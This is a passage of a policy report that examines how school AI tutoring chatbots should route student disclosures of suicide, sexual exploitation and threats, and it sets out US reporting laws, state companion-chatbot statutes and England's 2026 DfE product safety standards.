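O'Daffer and Bloss found that students whose only device comes from the school are under more surveillance, because classmates with a laptop at home can write on that instead. They also warn that biased algorithms may flag students from historically marginalised groups more often. This is plausible, but their study didn't measure it, and the totals from Lawrence and Vancouver don't break down alerts by race or disability.

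The evidence of uneven treatment is stronger for what happens after a threat. ProPublica reported that many of the children charged in Tennessee had disabilities and were students of colour. A study of four Colorado districts found that Black students, Native American students, boys and students with disabilities were overrepresented in threat assessments. In Florida, Cornell found that Black students were slightly more likely than white students to be suspended or expelled after an assessment, but the gap was much smaller than the national average for school discipline. Cornell also found that students with disabilities were not disciplined more harshly than others. Careful assessments may therefore reduce unfair punishment without making the choice of whom to assess any fairer.

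An accurate alert can also harm a student. At least six students in the Vancouver documents had written about being gay, transgender or unsure of their gender, so the alerts may have revealed this to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a student's unsupportive family had learned the student was LGBTQ+ because of an alert about self-harm. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle. A tutoring chatbot could avoid some of this harm by sending the counsellor the sentences about self-harm first and letting the counsellor decide what the family needs to know.

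Some students learn that their school monitors them only when the software flags them. Parents told the Seattle Times and the Associated Press that schools either hadn't disclosed the software or had buried the notice in long technology forms, according to a summary of the investigation carried by Newsday (2025). Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, warns that schools now monitor even email drafts written off campus and treat them as grounds for punishment. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, said she was "too scared to be curious" after she found out about Gaggle, and she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

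## US law on who must report, what and to whom

Most US reporting duties fall only on certain people or companies, though Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence applies to anyone who learns of one. If a twelve-year-old tells her school's chatbot tutor, "my coach keeps asking me for naked pictures", state law probably requires her teacher to report the coach once the teacher has read the message. Federal law may also require the tutoring company to report him, though that is less certain. Newer state chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide and would do little for her.

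### The teacher who reads the alert

Every state requires some people to report suspected child abuse, and teachers are nearly always among them. California's Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act lists the occupations it covers, including teachers, classroom aides, school administrators, doctors and therapists. These mandated reporters must make a report if, through their work, they learn or reasonably suspect that someone has abused a child.

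Reasonable suspicion is a low standard that doesn't require certainty. It is met if a reasonable person with the same training would suspect abuse on the same facts. The girl's one sentence probably meets it, because the Act treats persuading a child to pose for sexual pictures as exploitation. Her teacher doesn't have to find out whether the story is true before reporting it, and shouldn't try, because untrained questioning can distort what a child later tells a specialist.

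In California, a teacher must phone the police or the county child welfare agency immediately, or as soon as practicable, and send a written report within 36 hours of receiving the information. Telling the principal doesn't fulfil this duty. A teacher who fails to report commits a misdemeanour and risks up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. Other states set different deadlines. In some, the child welfare agency investigates only parents and other caregivers, so a report about a coach may go to the police instead.

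An automated alert makes the deadline harder to apply. The tutor might email a teacher at 9 pm on Friday, and she might not open the email until 8 am on Monday. If she received the information when the email arrived, her written report was due 36 hours later, at 9 am on Sunday. The more natural reading is that the 36 hours start when she reads the email, because she can't suspect abuse before she has seen the alert. But the Act dates from 1980, when teachers learned of abuse from injuries or conversations, and it has no rule for unread alerts.

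Khanmigo may email the same alert to several teachers. Under California's law, each teacher who reads it has a duty to report, though they can agree that one of them will make a joint report. Without that agreement, a teacher who assumes a colleague has phoned could break the law. The duty applies however the software labels the message, so a teacher must report the coach even if the girl's message is labeled as sexual misconduct.

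The chatbot has no such duty because these laws apply to people, usually in particular jobs. Reviewers at tutoring companies rarely hold one of the listed jobs, although licensed clinicians, like those who read chats for Alongside, may. Some states, including Texas, require anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a child has been abused to report it. That would include a company reviewer in Dallas who finds such cause in a Dallas student's chat. It is less clear what duty to report a reviewer in Ohio has when the child is in Texas.

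Kira Learning reminds teachers who receive its alerts that they may be mandated reporters, and advises them to call 911 if a student is in immediate danger. It describes the duty to report as covering suicidal thoughts as well as abuse, which is broader than most child abuse laws. Those laws concern harm that other people do to a child, or a parent's failure to provide care. When a student is suicidal, the teacher's obligations usually come from school policy or separate state rules, and the first call is normally to a counsellor and a parent.

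### The company's duty to report sexual exploitation

Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires online companies to report certain apparent crimes against children "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of them, but sets no deadline in hours. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police.

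Until 2024, the duty mainly covered child sexual abuse material, meaning sexual images and videos of children. The girl has described a request but sent no picture, so under the old rule a company that read her message would probably not have had to report it. The REPORT Act, which became law on 7 May 2024, added child sex trafficking and enticement to the duty. Enticement means using the internet, a phone or the mail to persuade, or try to persuade, someone under 18 to engage in illegal sexual activity, which under federal law includes making sexual images of a child.

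If the coach has been texting the girl, her message may therefore describe a crime that the company must report. If he has only asked her in the changing room, the enticement law probably doesn't apply, although the teacher's duty to report under state law still does. The company can't tell from her message how he asked, but it could reasonably treat "keeps asking me" as enough to report, since NCMEC accepts tips from anyone and the police can find out the rest.

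It is also unclear whether the duty covers a crime that took place outside the company's service. Congress wrote the law with email and social media companies in mind, whose services carry the illegal images or the abuser's messages. A tutoring chatbot only receives a student's account of the crime afterwards. But the law covers facts that point to an apparent violation and doesn't limit them to violations on the company's own service, which favours reporting.

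The phrase "actual knowledge" is harder to apply. A company has it once a human reviewer reads the girl's message, but probably not if a classifier gives the message a score of 0.7 at midnight, when nobody is on duty. A prosecutor might argue otherwise if the company had ignored thousands of flags. The law also doesn't require providers to monitor users or to search, screen or scan for abuse. The reason is partly constitutional. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat the searches as the government's own, which would normally require a warrant.

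Under these rules, a tutoring company that pays people to read flagged chats will acquire knowledge of what students disclose, along with the duties that follow. It may acquire neither if it leaves its alerts to software. Schools can correct for this by requiring human review in their contracts.

The REPORT Act requires a provider that reports to keep the contents of the report for one year. The previous requirement was 90 days, which could run out before an overworked police unit asked for the records. The Act also raised the fines for companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report. The maximum is now $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for a later one for providers with fewer than 100 million monthly users, and $850,000 and $1 million for larger providers. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, hopes the higher fines will persuade companies to put more resources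 into reporting.

### Whether a tutoring company is a provider

The reporting duty covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. The U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) grouped both under the term "provider", but their definitions date from the 1980s.

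A chatbot tutor fits neither definition neatly. Students do send it messages, but some courts have held that a company doesn't become a communication service just because customers write to it through its website. A tutor that let classmates chat with one another, as Rori's designers hope it will, would have a weaker claim to be exempt. Any chatbot tutor also processes what students type, which sounds like remote computing. A company could argue that it doesn't serve the public because it serves only pupils at schools that have signed contracts, but one could reply that any school can buy the tutor.

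The company that supplies the language model may have a separate duty to report. Several tutoring chatbots send messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, and OpenAI already reports abuse material to NCMEC. But a supplier may see only an account number and a line of text, while the tutoring company or the school knows which child wrote it. So a tutoring company shouldn't rely on its supplier to report, and if it is unsure whether it has a duty itself, it can file a tip anyway.

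### An account, an image and a request

The girl's message describes abuse in words, so it isn't illegal for her to write it or for her teacher to keep it. Federal law defines child pornography, its term for abuse material, as a visual depiction, which excludes even explicit text. The school should save the message because it is evidence.

If she uploads a sexually explicit picture she has already sent the coach, different laws apply. Many chatbot tutors accept photographs of worksheets, so this could happen. It is illegal even for a well-meaning adult to possess or distribute a sexually explicit image of a child. A provider that knows about such an image must report it to NCMEC. A teacher should phone the police and ask how to preserve the image, and shouldn't forward it to the principal. A tutoring company shouldn't put it in an alert email either. Software that sends schools screenshots,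 such as Gaggle, needs a different procedure for these images.

A girl in this position may fear that she committed a crime by taking the picture. The REPORT Act gives some federal protection from liability to a child who reports an image of themselves. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this protection also covers the child's representative, such as a parent or a mandated reporter. State laws on pictures that teenagers take of themselves vary, so the federal protection may not be enough. Telling her that she is not the one in trouble would still help.

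If a student asks the tutor to make a nude picture of a classmate, a realistic image could be illegal abuse material even though no camera was involved. If the tutor refuses, no image exists, but the company may still report the request as a planned crime, and might have to report it if it amounts to an attempt. If the student asks for an obscene story instead, the duty to report images doesn't apply, although the request might still reveal that the student is harassing the classmate.

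The law distinguishes victims from possible offenders, but a moderation classifier may put both in the same category. A company that relies only on that category could report a victim's chat as if she had asked for abuse material.

### What privacy law lets a school share

Teachers sometimes worry that student privacy law prevents them from passing on a disclosure. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, or FERPA, generally bars schools that receive federal education money from releasing personal details in student records without consent from a parent, or from the student once they turn 18. FERPA probably covers chat logs that a tutoring company keeps for a school, but it doesn't cover chats in a personal ChatGPT account, because OpenAI doesn't hold them for a school.

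In an emergency, FERPA allows a school to share a record without consent if the recipient needs it to protect the health or safety of the student or somebody else. The Education Department's regulations require an "articulable and significant threat", so staff must be able to explain what the danger is. If they had a rational basis for their decision at the time, the department won't replace their judgement with its own. The school must record the threat and whom it told.

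This exception would let a school tell a crisis team that a student plans to kill herself tonight, or warn Marcus's family that a classmate has threatened to stab him on Thursday. It also normally covers a report about a coach who still sees the girl every week. It wouldn't justify giving Marcus's parents the classmate's whole counselling history, which they don't need to keep their son safe. It also wouldn't justify a standing arrangement to send every flagged chat to the police.

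FERPA permits these disclosures and doesn't require them. The duty to act comes from other laws, such as the state's child abuse statute.

Parents' access to records is sometimes a greater danger. FERPA gives a parent the right to inspect a child's records within 45 days of asking. If the man asking for pictures were the girl's father, he could ask the school for her chats. Staff who find a disclosure about a parent should therefore ask the child welfare agency or the school's lawyer in advance how to handle a records request from that parent.

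### California's rule for suicidal users

California was the first state to pass a broad law on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

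SB 243 does not require operators to alert anyone. A chatbot that shows a suicidal student the 988 number complies on this point even if no adult learns of the student's message. Rori's fixed message in 2024, which gave no helpline, and Skill Struck's silence would both have fallen short if the law had applied to them. The law does not require a protocol for abuse or for threats to other people.

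From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The reports must not include personal information, and the office will publish the data. These will be some of the first public figures of their kind, but a count of referrals is a poor measure of detection. In the invented district described earlier, software raised 1,090 alerts, of which 90 were real, and missed ten disclosures. A chatbot with the same record would report 1,090 referrals, and nobody could tell from that number how many disclosures it had missed.

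SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Whether a tutor counts as a companion

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition has no exclusion for education, though it does exclude bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research and similar purposes, as well as some video game characters and voice assistants.

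Lawyers disagree about how broad this definition is. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes the law as covering a narrow group of chatbots designed to engage people in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. On that reading, a maths tutor would fall outside it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) argues that a system can meet the definition without being designed for companionship, if it can remember past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) also says the definition may cover tutors.

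The broader reading fits the text better, since the statute refers to a chatbot's capabilities, not its purpose. Alongside's Kiwi, which talks with students about friendships and stress, would be hard to exclude. Coverage of Khanmigo and SchoolAI is less certain and might depend on how much they remember. A program that only marks fractions is probably not covered. A tutoring company near the line would be wise to comply anyway, because adding a crisis line costs far less than defending a lawsuit.

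A later California law also suggests that educational chatbots can count as companions. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, uses the same definition but exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use. That exemption would be unnecessary if educational chatbots were never companions. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text, shows no matching exemption for schools. A school district that gives students a chatbot might count as an operator, because the term covers any person who makes one available to users in the state.

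### Adam's Law and alerts to parents

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law will require more of operators that admit children. Once an operator judges that the danger of suicide or self-harm is "credible and imminent", it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, let the child connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. It may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. These conditions address two problems in ChatGPT's teen accounts: an alert could endanger a child like the invented girl whose father was abusive, and the chatbot promised not to contact a parent when alerts were on.

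An operator can satisfy this rule with a helpline button alone. Alerting a school counsellor isn't one of the listed options, so a covered tutor that did so would still have to offer the button or notify a parent. The June draft of the bill would have required notice to linked parents within 12 hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final law requires notice "as soon as practicable", which could be faster but is harder to enforce.

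By default, a child could use a covered tutor for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent could change those limits. The text has no exception for a child in crisis. It also bars a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Kiwi asks clinical screening questions, so a court might have to decide whether that is an attempt to diagnose.

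Adam's Law does little for the girl with the coach. It allows a chatbot to give children information about abuse and forbids it to discourage them from telling an appropriate adult, but it doesn't require the company to tell such an adult.

Adam's Law also leaves a six-month gap in protections for minors. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it repeals SB 243's special protections for minors, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content, but most of the replacements start six months later. Until then, this part of California law, as written, wouldn't stop operators from switching those protections off, though they would be foolish to do so. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force throughout, so a suicidal student would still be referred to a helpline.

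### Other states' laws in December 2026

About a dozen states now regulate companion chatbots, and many of the laws passed in 2026 have not yet taken effect. The table compares the laws whose terms matter most for a school tutoring chatbot.

| Law | What it requires after a disclosure | Is a school tutor covered? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referral for suicide or self-harm | Disputed | In force; annual reports start July 2027 |
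| California Adam's Law | Crisis referral, plus parent notice or direct helpline access for an imminent threat | Disputed; only colleges are exempt | Signed; starts January 2027, with most duties from July |
| Washington HB 2225 | Crisis referral, including for eating disorders | Not if narrowly tailored to the curriculum | Passed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Crisis referral, then further intervention if the user continues | Not if the software is solely for education | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
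| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Protocol for suicide; if the user is a known minor, stop engaging on sexual conduct with a minor | Probably not if closed to the general public | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) exempts tools designed solely for specific, curriculum-aligned learning if they don't offer "open-ended conversational companionship". Mathspace's Milo, which answers questions about practice problems, would probably qualify, but Kiwi wouldn't, and a general assistant like Skill Struck's might not.

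These exemptions depend on a tool's purpose, but a student can disclose something to any program that accepts free text. The girl who wrote "i wont be here next week" was working on fractions at the time. Washington exempts a video game's chatbot only if it cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, but it exempts educational chatbots without that condition. A better exemption would free educational chatbots from the rules on romance and emotional dependence but still require them to respond to a suicidal user.

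Colorado's law could work against a child who reports abuse. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises a duty to stop engaging when a user the operator knows is a minor sends a prompt about sexual conduct with a minor. The rule should keep chatbots out of sexual conversations with children, but a company that applied it with a crude filter would also cut off a twelve-year-old describing what her coach wants. An April draft exempted narrowly tailored school tools, and the law covers only services open to the general public, so it should not cover many school tutoring chatbots, but it would cover ChatGPT.

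New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including encouraging self-harm. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Gluck told LaCasse that the law's broad wording makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. That uncertainty might affect a tutoring chatbot that replies warmly to a distressed student. Nebraska's law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

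Threats to other people get the least attention in state chatbot laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that only Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis protocols to harm to others or imminent violence. Even in those states, the protocol refers the person making the threat to crisis services but wouldn't warn Marcus.

Idaho, Utah and Virginia have also passed or updated laws on AI or technology in classrooms. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists these separately from the companion chatbot laws.

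### Who must act, and how fast

The table covers a student using a school's chatbot tutor. Where a duty depends on an unsettled question, the table includes the condition.

| Disclosure | Who must act | Whom they tell | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's account of sexual abuse, or of an adult asking for pictures | A teacher or other mandated reporter who learns of it | Police or the child welfare agency | In California, by phone immediately or as soon as practicable, and in writing within 36 hours; other states differ |
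| The same account, if it points to online enticement or trafficking | The company, if it is a provider and has actual knowledge | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible |
| A sexually explicit image of a child | The company, on the same conditions; a mandated reporter who learns of it | NCMEC; police or the child welfare agency | As soon as reasonably possible; the state's deadline |
| A request to generate such an image | The company, if the request is itself an apparent crime; otherwise reporting is optional | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible, where the duty applies |
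| Suicidal thoughts, in California | The operator, if the tutor is a companion chatbot | The student, who gets a crisis referral | SB 243 sets no time |
| An imminent risk of suicide, in California from July 2027 | The operator, on the same condition | A linked parent, or the student through direct access to a helpline | Parent notice as soon as practicable |
| Suicidal thoughts that a teacher reads | School staff, under school policy or state rules | Usually a counsellor and a parent; FERPA allows wider sharing in an emergency | Set by the school or state |
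| A threat to a classmate | Depends on the state; in Tennessee, anyone who learns of a credible threat of mass violence | In Tennessee, the police and the school | In Tennessee, immediately |

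## England's 2026 safety standards for AI products in schools

England's standards for AI products in schools call for a product to alert a named member of staff, while most US chatbot laws require little more than a crisis referral. Suppliers have no legal duty to follow the English standards, which appear in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January. The standards are mainly for companies that sell to schools and colleges. A company that builds its tutor on another firm's language model is still responsible for the whole product.

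The member of staff is the designated safeguarding lead (DSL), who is responsible for child protection in a school or college. The Key's *Every school should have a DSL* describes the DSL as a senior employee who also covers online safety, supports other staff and works closely with children's social care. A DSL will usually know more about suicide and abuse than the class teachers who receive Khanmigo's alerts, and may already know that a student's family has a social worker.

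### What should happen after a disclosure

The standards list seven signs of distress that a product should detect: mentions of suicide, phrases that suggest isolation, negative emotional cues, references to mental health conditions, patterns of use that indicate a crisis, spikes in night-time use, and repeated refusal to end a session. If a fifteen-year-old types "no one will help. i want to die" to her school's chatbot tutor, her message contains the first two.

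Several of these signs depend on behaviour over time, so a moderation classifier that scores one message at a time would miss them. The girl who typed "i wont be here next week" while adding fractions might stand out if she had also started logging in at two in the morning. However, logging in that late would also flag a student who was only rushing to finish her coursework.

The product should then respond in tiers. The standards list two: "soft signposting" to suitable support pages and a flag to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL). They don't specify which signs require a flag, and they include no emergency tier, such as contacting the police or a reviewer on night duty. The reply should never suggest keeping a secret and should always direct the student to human help, which can mean teachers, family, peers or crisis services. The supplier can choose among these, so it can avoid sending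 a child to a parent who is hurting them.

Each developer should also publish a mental health crisis protocol, though the standards don't specify what it should contain. Khan Academy, Playlab and Kira don't describe what a suicidal student sees, and schools could learn this from a published protocol before they buy.

The standards also don't set a target for precision or sensitivity, and some of the signs are very common. If 1,000 students each wrote 20 messages a week and one message in 100 contained a negative emotional cue, the product would detect 200 a week. At three minutes each, the DSL would need ten hours to read them. A sensible supplier would respond to most of these by pointing the student to support and flag only stronger signs, but it would then have to decide how many missed disclosures to accept.

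A student who writes "my coach keeps asking me for naked pictures" may show no distress. The standards cover her message under a separate rule that products should alert staff to "disclosures that indicate a possible safeguarding issue". This rule is broader than the categories most classroom tutors publish, and it should also cover the threat to stab Marcus. But it has no examples, so a supplier using a ready-made moderation classifier might wrongly believe it had complied.

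### Confirming the contact before activation

During set-up, the product should require the school to enter contact details for its designated safeguarding lead (DSL) or an equivalent authority. Someone should confirm those details before the product is activated, and schools should be able to update them easily. The supplier should use them to send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale".

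This rule would prevent the problem with Khanmigo's administrator alerts, which nobody receives by default. It would work best if the supplier sent a test alert and kept the product switched off until the DSL replied. But the standards don't describe how to confirm the details, so a supplier could ask whoever sets up the software to tick a box, which wouldn't catch a mistyped address.

The rule also relies on one contact. If that person is ill, has left or is the subject of the disclosure, the alert may go unread or to the wrong person. Suppliers should ask for a second contact and repeat the test every term.

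The agreed timescale matters most at night. Durbridge (2026) explains in *KCSiE 2026* that a DSL must always be available during school hours in term time. If the DSL first sees the Friday message at 8.30 on Monday morning, the student has waited 59 and a half hours. A school and supplier could agree to that delay and still meet the standard as written. The standards call for products to detect night-time use, but they don't require anyone to be awake to respond.

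### What the 2026 version added

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, published in January 2025, called its contents "expectations". It already expected products to alert staff to possible safeguarding disclosures, but included very little about how they should do so.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about disclosures | To "local supervisors" | To local supervisors, with high-risk alerts to the DSL |
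| Contact details | Not mentioned | Entered and confirmed before activation |
| Speed of alert | Not mentioned | A timescale agreed with the school |
| Signs of distress | None listed | Seven listed |
| Reply to the student | Support resources if the student seeks prohibited content | Also a tiered response to distress that always directs the student to human help |
| Crisis protocol | Not mentioned | Developer maintains and publishes one |
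| Time limits | Not mentioned | Breaks suggested, then a hard limit |
| Filtering | Built in or added separately | Built in |

Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, writes that many of the changes in the update reflect what students said in a consultation called Have Your Say. The law firm Stone King notes in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* that the update did not substantively change what suppliers must do under existing legislation.

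### How the standards relate to the law

Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* reported when the standards came out that they are non-statutory. Suppliers therefore don't break the law merely by ignoring them. In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, the government says only that it encourages companies to comply.

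Schools are under more pressure because the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026) is statutory guidance. Phillipson (2026), the education secretary, told Parliament that every school and college in England must have regard to it. This means a school has to take it into account and needs a good reason to depart from it.

According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, the edition of the guidance in force since 1 September refers schools to the AI document, under its old title of "expectations", for help applying filtering and monitoring requirements to AI. The reference doesn't make the standards law, but a school would struggle to explain why it had never looked at them. The guidance also lists harmful interactions with AI chatbots as an online risk and requires schools to review their filtering and monitoring at least once a year. During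 that review, staff could type an invented disclosure into the tutor and check whether the DSL hears about it.

Data protection law applies to suppliers and schools whether or not they follow the standards. Both must assess the risks before any high-risk use of personal data, which could include monitoring what children type. Under a code from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, services for children should tell them clearly if they are being monitored.

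None of this prevents an alert. The standards cite a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 on safeguarding children. It allows an organisation to use sensitive information, such as details of a child's mental health, without consent if this is necessary to protect the child and getting consent is impossible, impractical or likely to undermine that protection.

### Detecting disclosures without inviting them

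A product should avoid "prompting or engaging learners in conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive topics", but it should detect those topics when they come up. The two rules are mostly compatible, because a maths tutor can stick to maths and still notice when a student writes that she wants to die. Phillipson gave the reason for caution at a London summit, warning that AI which mimics people can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children.

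If a student writes "i wont be here next week", a chatbot could ask an open question such as "What's happening next week?" to tell a holiday from a suicide plan. Specialists in interviewing children recommend open questions, but this one invites a personal disclosure, which is against the standards. A cautious supplier would have its chatbot direct the student to an adult and alert the DSL without asking. That is safe if somebody reads the alert soon, which is less likely at 9 pm on a Friday. The department should allow one or two short questions to find out whether a student is in danger.

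The standards conflict much more fundamentally with wellbeing chatbots. Alongside's Kiwi is designed to talk with students about stress and friendships, but under the standards every prompt should relate to a learning task. The standards also discourage names and avatars that suggest a person, so Kiwi's cartoon llama might have to be removed. An English school that wanted to use Kiwi would have to argue that coping skills are part of the curriculum or accept that the product doesn't meet the standards.

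### Supportive but "non-validating"

The standards call for supportive, "non-validating and non-pathologising" language but define none of these terms. "Non-pathologising" presumably means that a chatbot shouldn't tell a sad student that she has a disorder. "Non-validating" is harder to interpret, because therapists use "validation" to mean acknowledging that someone's feelings are understandable, which doesn't require agreeing with the person's beliefs or plans.

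The table shows four invented replies to a student who writes "failed again. everyone would be better off without me".

| Reply | Does it meet the standards? |
|---|---|
| "You may be right that they would cope." | No. It endorses a dangerous belief. |
| "I'm so worried about you. This sounds like depression." | No. It suggests a diagnosis, and the system claims an emotion. |
| "That sounds like a really painful day. Please tell an adult you trust now, or call Childline." | Yes, if the rule is only against endorsing the belief. Perhaps not, if it also covers feelings. |
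| "This system cannot discuss that. Contact an adult or Childline." | Yes on the strict reading, though it is barely supportive. |

The third reply is the best. The protocol that worked for Goel and colleagues also acknowledged the disclosure, which supports interpreting the standards to allow this reply. If suppliers adopt the strict interpretation to be safe, students may get cold refusals instead.

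The department may have been thinking of chatbots that agree with everything a user writes, since its section on manipulation forbids flattery. The department could clarify this by replacing "non-validating" with a rule against endorsing hopeless beliefs or harmful plans.

### A time limit that locks the student out

Products should suggest breaks and then enforce a limit on session length that the student can't bypass. At the limit, the system ends the session and blocks further interaction until a teacher or administrator resets it. The standards let the supplier or school set the limit.

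The limit is meant to prevent students from becoming dependent on the chatbot, but it has no exception for students in distress. If the student in the Friday example reaches her limit at 10 pm, an hour after her disclosure, she could be locked out for 58 and a half hours, until 8.30 on Monday morning. A teacher can override the limit and record a reason, but only if they know about the disclosure and are at a computer. The standards also treat repeated refusal to end a session as a sign of distress, so the students most likely to reach the limit include some who are showing signs of distress.

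Suspending the limit after any disclosure would be kinder, but students would soon learn to get more time by typing something sad. A supplier could instead keep the lock and show Childline's number on the locked screen, with a notice that the DSL has received an alert and when they are likely to read it. Nothing in the standards prevents this. Letting the student add a message for the DSL would be even better, though it might count as the "further interaction" that the limit is meant to block. The department should explicitly permit it.

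### Published claims and missing checks

Some suppliers have published their own assessments against the standards. Teachmate makes AI tools for teachers, and its chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department on developing the standards. In its assessment, Teachmate states that the mental health standard doesn't apply because students never use its platform. That reasoning makes sense for software that writes lesson plans, but less so for software that marks essays, because a student's essay can contain a disclosure that the software processes before any teacher reads it. The department doesn't list marking tools among the uses covered by its monitoring and mental health standards.

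Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* assesses Skye, an AI maths tutor that speaks with pupils. It turns the 13 headings in the standards into questions for suppliers, with examples of strong and weak answers. The questions are useful, but Third Space Learning sells Skye, so schools should check the company's answers about it themselves. They could start with the name "Skye", since the standards discourage names that suggest personhood.

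Others doubt that many products comply. Davies suspected in January that many of the tools schools were using or trying would not yet meet the new standards. LGfL, a charity that provides technology and safeguarding advice to schools, wrote in *Artificial Friends, Real Risks* that it was hard to see "many (if any?!)" chatbots that did. It cited the rules against human-like design and the requirement that the tool itself report concerns to a DSL. LGfL's opinion is informed but not based on a test, and the charity has an interest in monitoring software, which it uses to collect data on pupils' chats.

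LGfL adds that no agency makes sure the AI available to children is safe. The UK Safer Internet Centre runs an accreditation scheme, but it covers filtering and not monitoring, as Powell explains in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*. A product could therefore be accredited for blocking harmful pages without anyone having checked whether its alerts reach a DSL. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that paperwork doesn't show whether a system works safely in real conditions, and called for independent audits of what products actually do.

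The University of Oxford is working with the department to make the standards easier to understand. The *Call for Submissions* from AIEOU, the university's AI in education group, invited people worldwide to submit imagined products that meet a standard, fail it or fall in between. The group planned to publish a selection in November. Oxford Education Deanery's *Exploring DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards with AIEOU* (2026) describes a related workshop for teachers and sixth-form students in Oxfordshire. The imagined products could settle what "non-validating" means, but they won't show which tutors comply because the call excluded reviews of real products.

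Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* on 10 November that the Department for Education was consulting on a certification scheme it would run itself, and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies joined. To be useful for disclosures, certification would have to include sending products made-up disclosures at different hours and timing the alerts.

Ministers may not want chatbots in schools at all. A week later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported the view of Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education. If he meant every chatbot, he contradicted his department's standards, which list personal tutors and chatbots among the educational uses they cover.

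### Quinly and the case for confidentiality

Quinly, a British wellbeing chatbot for schools, takes the opposite approach to alerts. Quinly's *Safeguarding and safety* explains that the DSL sees only anonymous patterns on a dashboard and never what an individual child typed. The dashboard might show a 40% rise in bullying disclosures in a month, a peak in anxiety on Sunday evenings, or the number of critical disclosures about suicide or abuse. When a child is in crisis, Quinly tells them to speak to their DSL, gives them Childline's number and explains how to call 999. Its break reminders never end the conversation.

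Quinly argues that children stop telling the truth once they suspect an adult at school might read what they write. It cites no particular study, but the concern is reasonable. A confidential service might at least give a helpline number to a student who would never tell an adult.

Quinly's legal argument is much weaker. It claims that sharing individual transcripts would be unlawful because the children's code and the department's standards both require companies to share only the data they need. But a DSL can't help a suicidal child without knowing who the child is. Under the standards, suppliers should store the minimum "necessary for monitoring and safeguarding", and their products should flag distress to the DSL and report on every learner's engagement. Anonymous totals can't do either, so Quinly doesn't appear to meet the standards it cites.

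Under the standards, reports to teachers should show how much personal information a student shares but not what it was, and only authorised staff should have access to the stored data. The standards don't specify whether an alert to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) should quote the student. A fair compromise would be to send the worrying sentences and keep the rest of the chat private, unless the DSL needs more to judge the danger.

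If Quinly's dashboard shows one critical disclosure about suicide on Sunday evening in a school of 1,000 students, the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) knows that a child may be about to die but not which one. Speaking to every student for five minutes would take 83 hours. Quinly expects the child to go to the DSL's office, and some will, but a student who has just written that no one will help is less likely to do so.

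Nobody has measured how many students would tell an adult after confiding in a confidential chatbot, or how many would still confide in one that sends alerts. Which approach brings more students to an adult's attention depends on both numbers. Suppose 100 students in danger would confide in a confidential chatbot, and 20 of them would then tell an adult. A chatbot that sent alerts and caught 90% of disclosures would do better if at least 23 of the 100 still confided in it. If 60 would have told an adult anyway, at least 67 would have to keep confiding. This comparison leaves out any comfort that students get from the conversation.

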